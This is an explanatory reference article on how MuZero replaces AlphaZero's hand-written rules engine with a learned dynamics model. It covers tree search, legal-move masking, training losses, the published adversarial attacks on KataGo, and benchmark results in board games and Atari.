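# MuZero's learned dynamics model and the replacement of hand-given environment rules

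## AlphaZero: searching over rules that people wrote

MuZero is a computer program that learns to play games and picks its moves by looking ahead. The AI laboratory DeepMind released it in 2019, two years after AlphaZero, which it builds on. AlphaZero looks ahead using a *rules engine*, a program written by people that gives the legal moves in any position, the position each move leads to, and whether the game is over. MuZero's search instead uses a neural network that learned from past games to predict the consequences of a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

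The rules engine made look-ahead possible. It also ensured that the search never considered an illegal move, and it let people read any position in the search and change a rule by changing the code. How much of this remains once a network has learned the rules depends on what the engine guaranteed. Those guarantees can be examined in AlphaZero because all its rules are written down.

### Planning and its vocabulary

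Both programs use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. The *environment* is whatever the program acts in, which is a game here but could be a machine or a building. A *state* is the situation at one moment, in enough detail to determine what can happen next. In chess, the state includes the right to castle and the number of times a position has already occurred, as well as the pieces on the board, because these also affect play. An *action* is one of the program's available choices, and a *reward* is the number that the environment returns after an action. Board games give a single reward at the end, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in a state. The *value* of a state is the total reward that the program can expect from there on, which in a board game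 is the expected result.

A *model* takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. A planner needs one because it compares actions by their consequences before committing to any of them. A chess player considering a queen sacrifice, for example, cannot play it, see the reply and then take it back. The planner must instead get the consequences from a program that imitates the game or a network that predicts it.

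Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience and act on it without planning ahead. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, before MuZero these methods led on Atari games, whose screens are hard to model, but lagged far behind in chess and Go, where a move's success can depend on one exact sequence of replies. Planning programs excelled when they were given the rules or an accurate simulator, but they could not be applied directly to robotics or industrial control, where neither was available.

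### The network and the engine

People wrote the model that AlphaZero uses in its search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a search that combines a neural network with a rules engine. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and a single number v. The probabilities, called the *policy prior*, are a first guess at how promising each move is, and v is an estimate of the expected result. The engine alone determines which moves are legal and what position each move leads to.

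Earlier chess programs contained much more human knowledge than AlphaZero. Stockfish, which won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, scored positions by features that people had designed, such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. Programs of its type also used opening books and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of these, but it was still given the rules of chess.

Its network started from random parameters and learned from games against itself. In each position the search, guided by the current network, produced a set of move probabilities π that improved on the network's own probabilities p. When the game ended, the engine supplied the result z. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

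l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² pulls the value estimate towards the results of real games, the term with log p pulls the policy prior towards the probabilities the search found, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets.

After nine hours of chess training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. It used one architecture for three games, whereas earlier programs had needed a separate design for each.

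### How the search works

AlphaZero searches with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree from the current position. The root is that position, the other nodes are positions that could arise later, and the branches are moves. A *simulation* is one pass from the root down to a new node and back up, and AlphaZero ran 800 of them for each move in training. For every move a from a position s, the tree stores the number of visits N(s,a), the mean value Q(s,a) returned by those visits, and the policy prior P(s,a).

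A simulation begins with *selection*. At each node it follows the move with the highest score:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits increase, so the search tries a poor move with a high prior a few times and then favours better ones. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the move that looks best for the opponent.

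The factor C sets the balance between the two terms. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who kept AlphaZero's search constants for the board games, give it as

C = 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)

It grows slowly, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 visits, so it is nearly constant in a search of AlphaZero's size.

*Expansion* follows when the path reaches a move not yet in the tree. The rules engine plays the move and returns the resulting position, which becomes a new node. In the *evaluation* step, the network takes this position and returns its value v and priors for the moves available from it.

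*Backup* then carries v up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its mean value becomes (N·Q + v) / (N + 1), where N and Q are the values before the simulation. After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses a move using only the visit counts at the root. In a match it plays the move with the most visits, and in training it picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visit count.

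Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which passes the single best leaf for each side up the tree, so the error from one badly misjudged position can reach the root. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network will make such errors, but that MCTS averages over them and they tend to cancel in a large subtree. This argument is reasonable if the errors point in different directions, but much weaker if the network makes the same mistake throughout the subtree.

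### Where the engine enters the search

According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search depends on the rules engine to determine state transitions, available actions, and when the game ends.

In the expansion step, the engine computes each new position exactly, so a position thirty moves deep is as accurate as the position after the first move. The pieces are on the correct squares, a king that has moved can no longer castle, and the count of repeated positions is right. If a model made small errors in predicting each position, those errors could compound over thirty steps.

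The engine also supplies the legal moves. For chess, AlphaZero's network has a fixed set of 4,672 outputs, one for each of 73 ways to move from each of the 64 squares, and nearly all of them are illegal in any one position. A *legal-move mask* sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. AlphaZero applies the mask at every node of the search tree.

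When a line reaches checkmate, the search stops there and backs up the engine's true result instead of the network's estimate. In Go, where the end of the game is less obvious, Silver and colleagues scored over-long games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring that a computer can apply mechanically. These exact results are the only values in the tree that do not come from the network. If the network misjudges a position one move before mate, searching one move further can correct the error.

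MuZero uses its learned model for all three jobs, except that it still masks illegal moves at the root of the search tree, where the real game can supply the legal ones.

Silver and colleagues list several ways AlphaZero also used knowledge of the rules outside its search. The network's inputs included castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress, and the layout of its outputs followed the way the pieces move. The program also set the amount of random noise it used to explore according to the typical number of legal moves. Their claim that AlphaZero used no knowledge "except the game rules" is still accurate, since these additions were all based on the rules.

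### One node with an illegal move

Suppose a node has three moves, A, B and X, of which X is illegal. The network's priors for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search has visited A six times and B three times.

| Move | Network's prior | Prior after the mask | Visits | Mean value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.735 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.702 |
| X (illegal) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cannot compete |

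The two legal priors add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.625 and 0.375. The node has nine visits, whose square root is 3, and C is 1.25. A therefore scores 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.625 × 3/7, or about 0.735, and B scores 0.35 + 1.25 × 0.375 × 3/4, or about 0.702, so the next simulation follows A. If it returns 0.40 again, A's score drops to about 0.709, because A now has seven visits, while B's rises to about 0.721, so the simulation after that follows B.

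The search normally doesn't select X, because X's prior is zero and its exploration term therefore stays at zero no matter how long the search runs. But if a program scores a loss as −1 and an untried move as 0, X could outrank the legal moves when they all lose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) prevents this in its statement of the algorithm by taking the maximum only over legal moves, which excludes X.

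### Enforcement, inspection and editing

The engine gives people three kinds of control over the planner, a division made for this reference rather than taken from the AlphaZero or MuZero papers. *Enforcement* means the planner's search cannot include a forbidden action. *Inspection* means a person can read what a search state represents. *Editing* means a person can change a rule and the change takes effect in the planner at once.

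The mask enforces the rules regardless of training. An AlphaZero with random parameters would play terrible chess, but it would never play or even examine an illegal move. Anyone can check this guarantee by testing the rules engine without the network.

Because the state transitions follow the rules of the game, every node is an ordinary position. A person can stop the search at any point, set up a node on a board and follow the line that led there. Silver and colleagues print AlphaZero's preferred continuation from each of twelve popular openings in standard chess notation, which a club player can read. Nobody can read the number v in the same way. The tree shows which positions the search considered and how highly the network rated them, but not why it rated them that way.

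A programmer can edit AlphaZero's rules because they are in code separate from the network. If a tournament abolished castling, the programmer could delete it from the list of legal moves, and the next search would include no castling at any depth. The network's priors and values would still come from games with castling, so the program might play poorly until someone retrained the network.

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it, partly addresses this problem. Its training games vary the scoring method, the rules on repetition and suicide, and the points that compensate White for moving second. The network receives the current rules as an input, so it should play sensibly when the rules change from one set it has trained on to another.

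### The attacks on KataGo

None of these controls applies to the network's evaluation of positions. KataGo trains by self-play as AlphaZero does, searches with exact rules, and plays far above human level, yet it can still misjudge positions badly.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A player may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who holds more of the board wins.

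Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They changed AlphaZero's training method so that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. The adversary's search also used KataGo's policy network to choose the replies, so that it planned against its real opponent. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions, then to versions with more search.

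The resulting adversary left some stones in territory that KataGo had nearly secured. KataGo, playing from its network without search, passed, and the adversary won by passing too, which ended the game. The mechanical scoring gave KataGo no points for the area where enemy stones still stood. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute.

Some observers suspected that KataGo was following human custom, since two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and it lost under rules it had trained on. The trick worked only when KataGo used little or no search. A likely reason is that two passes end the game, so even a short search reaches the engine's exact and unfavourable score.

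The researchers then patched KataGo by hand, which avoided retraining it. The patch stops KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched version. The patched KataGo was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when neither used search.

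The patch also shows how literally a program applies a written rule. It filters the move after the search has finished, so early passes can still occur inside the search tree, and the guarantee covers only the moves KataGo plays. The patch can also force a bad move in a *seki*, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. The right move there may be to pass, but if the only points left are in the standoff, the patched program has to play one of them.

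The patch blocked one bad move but did not change the network's judgement. Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary that used a different method. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it whole. With 600 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), this cyclic adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo, which had 4,096 visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs beat it.

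For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. Throughout the game, every move was legal, and every position in the tree was exact and readable by a person. An expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

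KataGo improved only slowly with more search. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, over 50 games each. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The network seems to overrate the ring in position after position, so MCTS's averaging over a large subtree probably leaves much the same error until some lines run far enough for the engine to remove the captured stones.

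### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary without using search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it soon won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

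In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences more thoroughly. They tested later KataGo networks, which had been trained on more of the special positions. They ran an arms race of their own, in which victim and adversary trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

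| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

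The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary's win rate against the arms-race program fell from 81% to 4% when the victim had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% when the victim had 65,536 visits. But no defence held against every adversary trained to break it, and some of those adversaries took far less computing to train than their victims, with the "gift" attack using only 6% as much.

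Researchers differ on the cause of this weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, attribute it mainly to the local view of convolutional networks. When they mixed transformer blocks into such a network, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. But Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer still lost most of its games to a cyclic attack, so convolution is unlikely to be the whole cause. The two results are compatible because Ju and colleagues tested their network only on a fixed set of games, without training a new adversary against it, and Tseng and colleagues found fixed attacks easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays its equal may never have to learn what happens to a ring.

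The "gift" attack involves no ring. It exploits superko, a rule in most versions of Go that forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. In this attack KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, so the engine forbids it, and a group of the adversary's stones that had been almost certain to be captured survives. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network even has an input that marks the moves superko makes illegal. Ignorance of the rule also cannot fully explain the mistake, since Tseng and colleagues note that the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without superko. The engine applied the rule correctly throughout, but the network's choices still led to a position where the rule kept KataGo from capturing the group.

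## MuZero: searching inside a learned model

MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but runs it on a learned model instead of a rules engine. Before 2019, most researchers who tried to plan with learned models trained those models to predict what the environment would look like after each action.

### Predicting the screen and predicting the value

On Atari games, learning a model meant predicting video. In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015) trained networks to generate future frames from recent ones and the player's actions. In some games, the predicted frames stayed realistic and useful for control for about 100 steps. But *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2018 survey that had found "no clear demonstration of successful planning with a learned model" on these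 games.

SimPLe, the program built by Kaiser and colleagues, predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action, then trains a policy inside the predicted video. Each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next, so errors compound, and SimPLe restarts the imagined game from a real frame about every 50 steps. Predicting pixels caused another difficulty, because most of a Pong screen is background and the ball covers only a few pixels. Kaiser and colleagues had to switch off the training signal from pixels that the network already predicted confidently, which they think let it concentrate on small objects that matter.

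SimPLe learned from 100,000 interactions per game, or about two hours of play. It outscored a model-free program tuned for the same small budget on 13 of 26 games and trailed it on the other 13. Most of its scores were far below human ones. In Alien, for example, it scored 617, compared with 7,128 for human testers and 228 for random play.

A planner doesn't need to predict images, however, if it can predict rewards. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network with an internal model that steps from one internal state to the next, producing a reward and a value each time. The network adds these up into a single prediction, and training adjusts the whole network to make that prediction accurate, without requiring the model to resemble the environment. An internal step need not correspond to a step of real time. On random mazes and a simulated pool table,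 the predictron made more accurate predictions than conventional networks. But its model did not include actions, so it could estimate future rewards but could not choose what to do.

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions. Its network encodes an observation as an abstract state, then predicts the next abstract state for each action, along with the reward and value. The training loss has terms for rewards, values and the time each action takes, but none for the abstract state. The paper compared this network with one that planned the same way but predicted the next observation. Both had to collect as many objects as possible in a small maze within 20 steps.

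When the objects stayed still, the two networks did about equally well, with average rewards of 9.29 for the value predictor and 9.30 for the observation predictor. When the objects moved at random, the value predictor scored 8.11. The observation predictor scored 7.55, slightly less than a simple rule of always heading for the nearest object. It tended to output a blurred average of the possible next pictures. The value of that blurred picture generally differs from the average value of the possible pictures, so the network's value estimates were wrong even when the blur was the best single guess. The value prediction network also outscored DQN, a standard model-free program, on seven of nine Atari games.

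Schrittwieser and colleagues call this network perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. It did not predict a policy, and it planned with a short look-ahead that followed the four best actions for three steps and a single action after that. MuZero adds the policy prior and AlphaZero's full search.

### The three functions

MuZero's learned model has three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

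pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The *representation function* h turns the observations o, up to the present time t, into a *hidden state* s⁰, which is a list of numbers. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns the policy prior p and the value v. The superscript k counts imagined steps, so k = 0 is the present. To look three moves ahead, the program runs h once on the real board position and then runs g three times, feeding each hidden state back in without using any further board positions. This repeated use of g is called *unrolling*.

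In chess, the hidden state consists of 256 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, or 16,384 numbers in all, which the program rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The grids are 19 by 19 in Go and 6 by 6 in Atari. The function h receives the last 8 board positions in Go and shogi, and the last 100 in chess so that the network can predict draws, some of which depend on how long the players have gone without a capture or a pawn move. In Atari, h receives the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, because an action may have no visible effect on the screen.

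The dynamics function produces numbers for any input, so it cannot reject an illegal move as a rules engine can. Schrittwieser and colleagues' encoding of chess moves includes a grid that marks whether the destination square is on the board. They needed this grid because the network's list of 4,672 moves includes some that would carry a piece off the board.

The dynamics function is also deterministic. The same hidden state and action always give the same result, which suits chess but not a game with dice.

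### One move, from search to storage

To choose a move in chess, MuZero first encodes the recent positions with its representation function. The prediction function then estimates the value of the current position and assigns a prior to each of the 4,672 moves. The real chess environment supplies the legal moves, and MuZero masks all others at the root. In training games, it also mixes random noise into the remaining priors so that it tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

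The search then runs 800 simulations and chooses moves by AlphaZero's formula with the same constants. Each branch stores a predicted reward and a next hidden state alongside the usual visit count, mean value and prior. In known parts of the tree, a simulation only looks these numbers up. When it reaches an untried move, it runs g once to get the new hidden state and f once to get that state's value and priors. Each simulation therefore requires computation of the same order as one of AlphaZero's.

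Board games give their only reward at the end, but Atari games give points along the way, so MuZero changes the backup. For a path of l imagined steps, the estimate returned to the root is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

The discount γ is 0.997 in Atari, which makes later rewards count slightly less, and 1 in board games. Suppose a path in an Atari game has three steps with predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and ends in a state with a predicted value of 50. The estimate is then 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50, or about 59.5.

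The exploration term in the search formula suits values between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 59.5 would overwhelm it. In a comment below his post *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) notes that the highest possible score is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. MuZero therefore rescales all values by the smallest and largest found in the tree so far, so it doesn't need a separate scale for each game.

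After the last simulation, MuZero picks a move from the visit counts at the root. *MuZero pseudocode*, a copy posted by the GitHub user ipsec of the pseudocode DeepMind released with the paper, gives the procedure for board games. For the first 30 moves, MuZero picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and after that it plays the most visited move. The chess environment carries out the move and returns the new position. MuZero then discards the tree and encodes the real position for the next search, so an error in an imagined position can lead to a bad move but cannot carry over into that search.

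For each move, MuZero stores the observation, the action, the reward, the share of visits that each root move received, and the search's value estimate. In board games, it keeps the latest million games. Separate machines play games and train the network at the same time, and the machines playing games use a new copy of the network after every 1,000 training steps.

### What the loss contains

To train the network, MuZero picks a position from a stored game, encodes it with h, and unrolls g for K = 5 steps using the moves that were really played. At each step it compares the network's three predictions with the record of the game:

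l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, as in AlphaZero.

| Prediction | Target | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | u, the reward the environment gave | No reward term | Cross-entropy |
| Value v | z, the return that followed | Final result, squared error | Ten steps of rewards plus a later search value, cross-entropy |
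| Policy p | π, the search's share of visits for each move | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |

Cross-entropy is a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from target probabilities. For Atari, MuZero also converts rewards and values into probabilities. Schrittwieser explains that this keeps the strength of the training signal independent of the size of the scores.

The value target in Atari is

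zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Here n is 10, and ν is the value the search estimated ten steps later. An Atari game can last 108,000 frames, so waiting for the final score would give a very noisy target. In a board game, z is the final result.

The network gets information about the rules from the policy target. Suppose White captures a knight on the second of the five steps. In the real game, the next search gave that knight's moves no visits because they were no longer legal, so their targets are zero. The network can match these targets only if the hidden state after two applications of g leads f to give the knight's moves almost no probability. Training backpropagates the error through all the unrolled steps, so f, g and h change together.

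No term in the loss compares a hidden state with anything. The loss does not require s² to encode the position on the board two moves later, or even to resemble what h would have produced from that position. Two networks with completely different hidden states have the same prediction loss if they predict the same rewards, values and policies. Reordering the 256 grids, with matching changes to the weights, would also leave every prediction unchanged. Training therefore does not assign a particular number to a particular piece or square.

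Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this freedom. A model that must reproduce the screen uses much of its capacity on detail that may not affect any decision. They write that MuZero can instead "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". They call the underlying idea *value equivalence*, meaning that a path through the model yields the same total reward as the corresponding path through the real environment, regardless of what the states in between look like.

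### What replaced the engine

AlphaZero's engine had three jobs inside the search, and in an appendix Schrittwieser and colleagues explain what MuZero does about each.

MuZero replaces the engine's exact state transitions with a learned dynamics function, g. Each node in the search tree holds a hidden state instead of a position. The search reaches a node thirty moves deep by applying g thirty times, each time to the previous output. Training unrolls g for only five steps, so any accuracy beyond that depth comes from generalisation.

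MuZero keeps the legal-move mask only at the root. Below the root, it has no real position in which to look up legal moves, so it gives every new node a branch for every move in the action set. In the pseudocode, the same function expands all nodes, but it receives the list of legal actions at the root and the full action set at every later node. Schrittwieser and colleagues say this works because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games.

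MuZero's search also gives no special treatment to the end of a game. It can continue past checkmate, and it always uses the network's value. To make this harmless, training treats the end of a game as an *absorbing state*, one that the game never leaves, so the network should keep predicting the same value however far the search goes. The pseudocode leaves the policy target empty in these states, so training does not teach the network which moves to prefer there.

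MuZero's tree therefore contains no exact results that could correct the network. If the network evaluates a position one move before mate incorrectly, searching one move further only adds another estimate from the same network.

MuZero still plays only legal moves, because it picks them at the root of the search tree, where illegal moves are masked. This guarantee is as strong as AlphaZero's and holds even for an untrained network. However, the moves MuZero simulates deeper in the tree may be illegal.

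### The same node without the mask

To see what the mask did, suppose the node from the earlier example, with legal moves A and B and illegal move X, lies below the root of MuZero's tree. Its visits and values are the same as before, but its priors now stay as the network gave them.

| Move | Network's prior | Visits | Mean value | Score with the mask | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
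| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.735 | 0.668 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.702 | 0.631 |
| X (illegal) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | cannot compete | 0.75 |

X scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.75, the highest of the three, so the next simulation follows it. The dynamics function returns a hidden state for the position after X, although no such position exists in chess. The prediction function gives that state a value, and the backup includes this value in the average for every move on the path to the root. An illegal move deep in the tree can therefore affect which legal move the program plays.

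The search first picks X only because of its prior, since the pseudocode gives an untried move a value of 0 on a scale from 0 (the worst result) to 1 (the best). After one visit, X's exploration term falls to about 0.40, while A's total score is about 0.68. The search therefore returns to X at once if the network gave it a value above about 0.29. An even game is 0.5 on this scale, so this can happen even if the network rates the imaginary position as rather bad.

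If the network has instead learned to give X a prior of 0.001, with A and B sharing the rest in the same proportion as before, X scores about 0.004, compared with about 0.73 for A and 0.70 for B. Even after 800 visits to the node, X's score is below 0.04, so an ordinary search never tries it. MuZero relies on training to produce priors this small.

A mask would set a move's prior to exactly zero, but the network's output function always gives it a prior above zero, so the exploration term of an untried move grows with the visits to its node. With a prior of 0.001, X's score would reach A's mean value of 0.40 after roughly 32,000 visits. MuZero trained with 800 simulations per move, but Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it in Go with ten seconds of search. At the training speed of 800 simulations in a tenth of a second, that is about 80,000 simulations. A single node could receive 32,000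 of them, so a longer search can try moves that a shorter one would leave out.

### What people still supplied

DeepMind's announcement *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that masters its games "without needing to be told the rules". This is accurate inside the search, but people still gave the program a good deal of information outside it.

MuZero's designers chose its set of actions. The network has 362 outputs for Go (one for each point and one for passing), 4,672 for chess, 11,259 for shogi and 18 for Atari. MuZero's problem would have been harder if it had also had to discover what counts as a move in shogi.

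MuZero's designers also chose how to encode the board and the moves. The observations are grids of the same shape as the board, and the hidden state keeps that shape. The dynamics function receives a chess move as eight grids, which mark the square a piece left, the square it went to and any promotion. The input for chess includes a history of 100 positions, which reflects human knowledge of how the game can be drawn. The pseudocode also accounts for whose turn it is when it backs up a value, and it sets the range of results in board games from −1 to 1. According to a comment in the code, this range is not strictly necessary but makes MuZero behave exactly like AlphaZero.

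People also gave MuZero the legal moves at the root of its search. A reader of *MuZero Intuition* asked whether the program could do without them. Schrittwieser answered that it could, because if MuZero is allowed to try illegal moves, it learns that they lead to a low value and avoids them. He reported no experiment, and his answer assumes that the environment penalizes illegal moves.

The largest contribution was a real environment that enforced the rules throughout training. In every self-play game, a correct implementation of chess, Go or shogi carried out the moves, ended the game and determined the result. Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's never called this program, but all the data used to train its network came from games the program ran.

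### The results of 2019

Schrittwieser and colleagues aimed to match AlphaZero in board games without its simulator of the rules. They trained MuZero on a million batches of 2,048 positions each, using 1,000 specialised processors to play games and 16 to train the network. They then rated it in matches where both players used 800 simulations per move. MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly passed it in Go.

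The Go result is a little surprising because MuZero's network was smaller, with 16 blocks of layers per evaluation compared with AlphaZero's 20. The researchers suggest, but did not separately test, that MuZero stores some of its calculation in the search tree. AlphaZero's network analyses each new position from scratch, while MuZero's hidden state can carry forward results computed for the previous position.

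*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports training a separate network for each of the 57 Atari games and averaging its score over 1,000 plays. Each play began with up to 30 idle actions to vary the starting position, because the Atari simulator is deterministic. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0% and human testers' performance is 100%.

| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
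|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-X (model-free) | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow (model-free) | 200 million | 231% | not given |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero had a modestly higher median score than R2D2 and outscored it in 42 of the 57 games. It also beat SimPLe in all 36 games for which SimPLe had a score, but that is a poor comparison of the two kinds of model because MuZero had far more training data. SimPLe had seen about 400,000 frames of each game, and MuZero had seen 50,000 times as many, which is more than ten years of continuous play.

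The averages also hide some complete failures. MuZero scored below the human testers in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take a long series of correct actions to earn any points, it scored 0, against 4,753 for the human testers. In Skiing and Solaris, it did worse than random play. A model trained to predict rewards and values has little to learn from until the program finds a reward, and tree search does not help if every branch has the same predicted value.

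MuZero Reanalyze is a variant for smaller amounts of data. It searches positions from stored games again with the latest network. The observations, actions and rewards stay the same, but the new search gives better policy targets, so the network can keep learning from the same game as it improves. Schrittwieser and colleagues took 80% of the policy targets from these new searches, although the 2020 announcement gives the figure as 90%. The variant trained on 200 million frames, or about five and a half weeks of play, and its median score was well above the best earlier result for that amount of data.

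The researchers also tested whether the learned model could support longer searches in Go than it was trained with. They took a network trained with a tenth of a second of search per move and gave it up to ten seconds. Its strength rose just as AlphaZero's did with the exact engine. The 2020 announcement reports that increasing the search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds added more than 1,000 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess and Go. That is similar to the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. This is good evidence that errors in the learned model did not accumulate enough to spoil deep searches in Go, at least in games against opponents that play normally. The experiment measured only playing strength, so it does not show that the imagined positions were legal.

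In Atari, by contrast, networks trained with 50 simulations per move improved slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. They also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy prior without looking ahead. The researchers suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. But the policy may also have already learned most of what search could add, and many Atari games may need little look-ahead. Searching the same games with the real Atari simulator would have helped to separate these explanations, as the comparison with AlphaZero did in Go, but the researchers did not report doing so.

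Search mattered more during training than afterwards. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks trained with more simulations per move learned faster and reached higher final scores when all the networks played with 50 simulations per move. MuZero learned an effective policy even with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. When the researchers kept the network but replaced the search-based training with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the network learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

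### Later versions

Other programs have since passed these Atari results. DeepMind's Agent57, a model-free program from 2020, scored above the human baseline on all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge. In 2021, MuZero Unplugged, which extends Reanalyze, set a new record for 200 million frames. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 outscored MuZero with the same number of frames and much less computation. DreamerV3 also learns a model but trains a policy on imagined play and does not search a tree when it acts.

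Most later work on MuZero removed an assumption of the original. The 2019 program needed a fixed list of actions, which a robot arm with continuously variable motors does not have. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert et al., 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small sample of actions from the policy at each node and searches only those. Stochastic MuZero, which learned to play backgammon, drops the assumption that an action always has the same result. Its model splits each step into the program's action and a chance event, such as a roll of the dice. Gwern Branwen's *‘MuZero’ directory* lists many of the later papers.

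Gumbel MuZero, published by Danihelka and colleagues in 2022, changes how MuZero's search selects actions at the root, so that even a few simulations should give a better policy on average. The original method can fail to improve on the policy prior when it has too few simulations to try every action.

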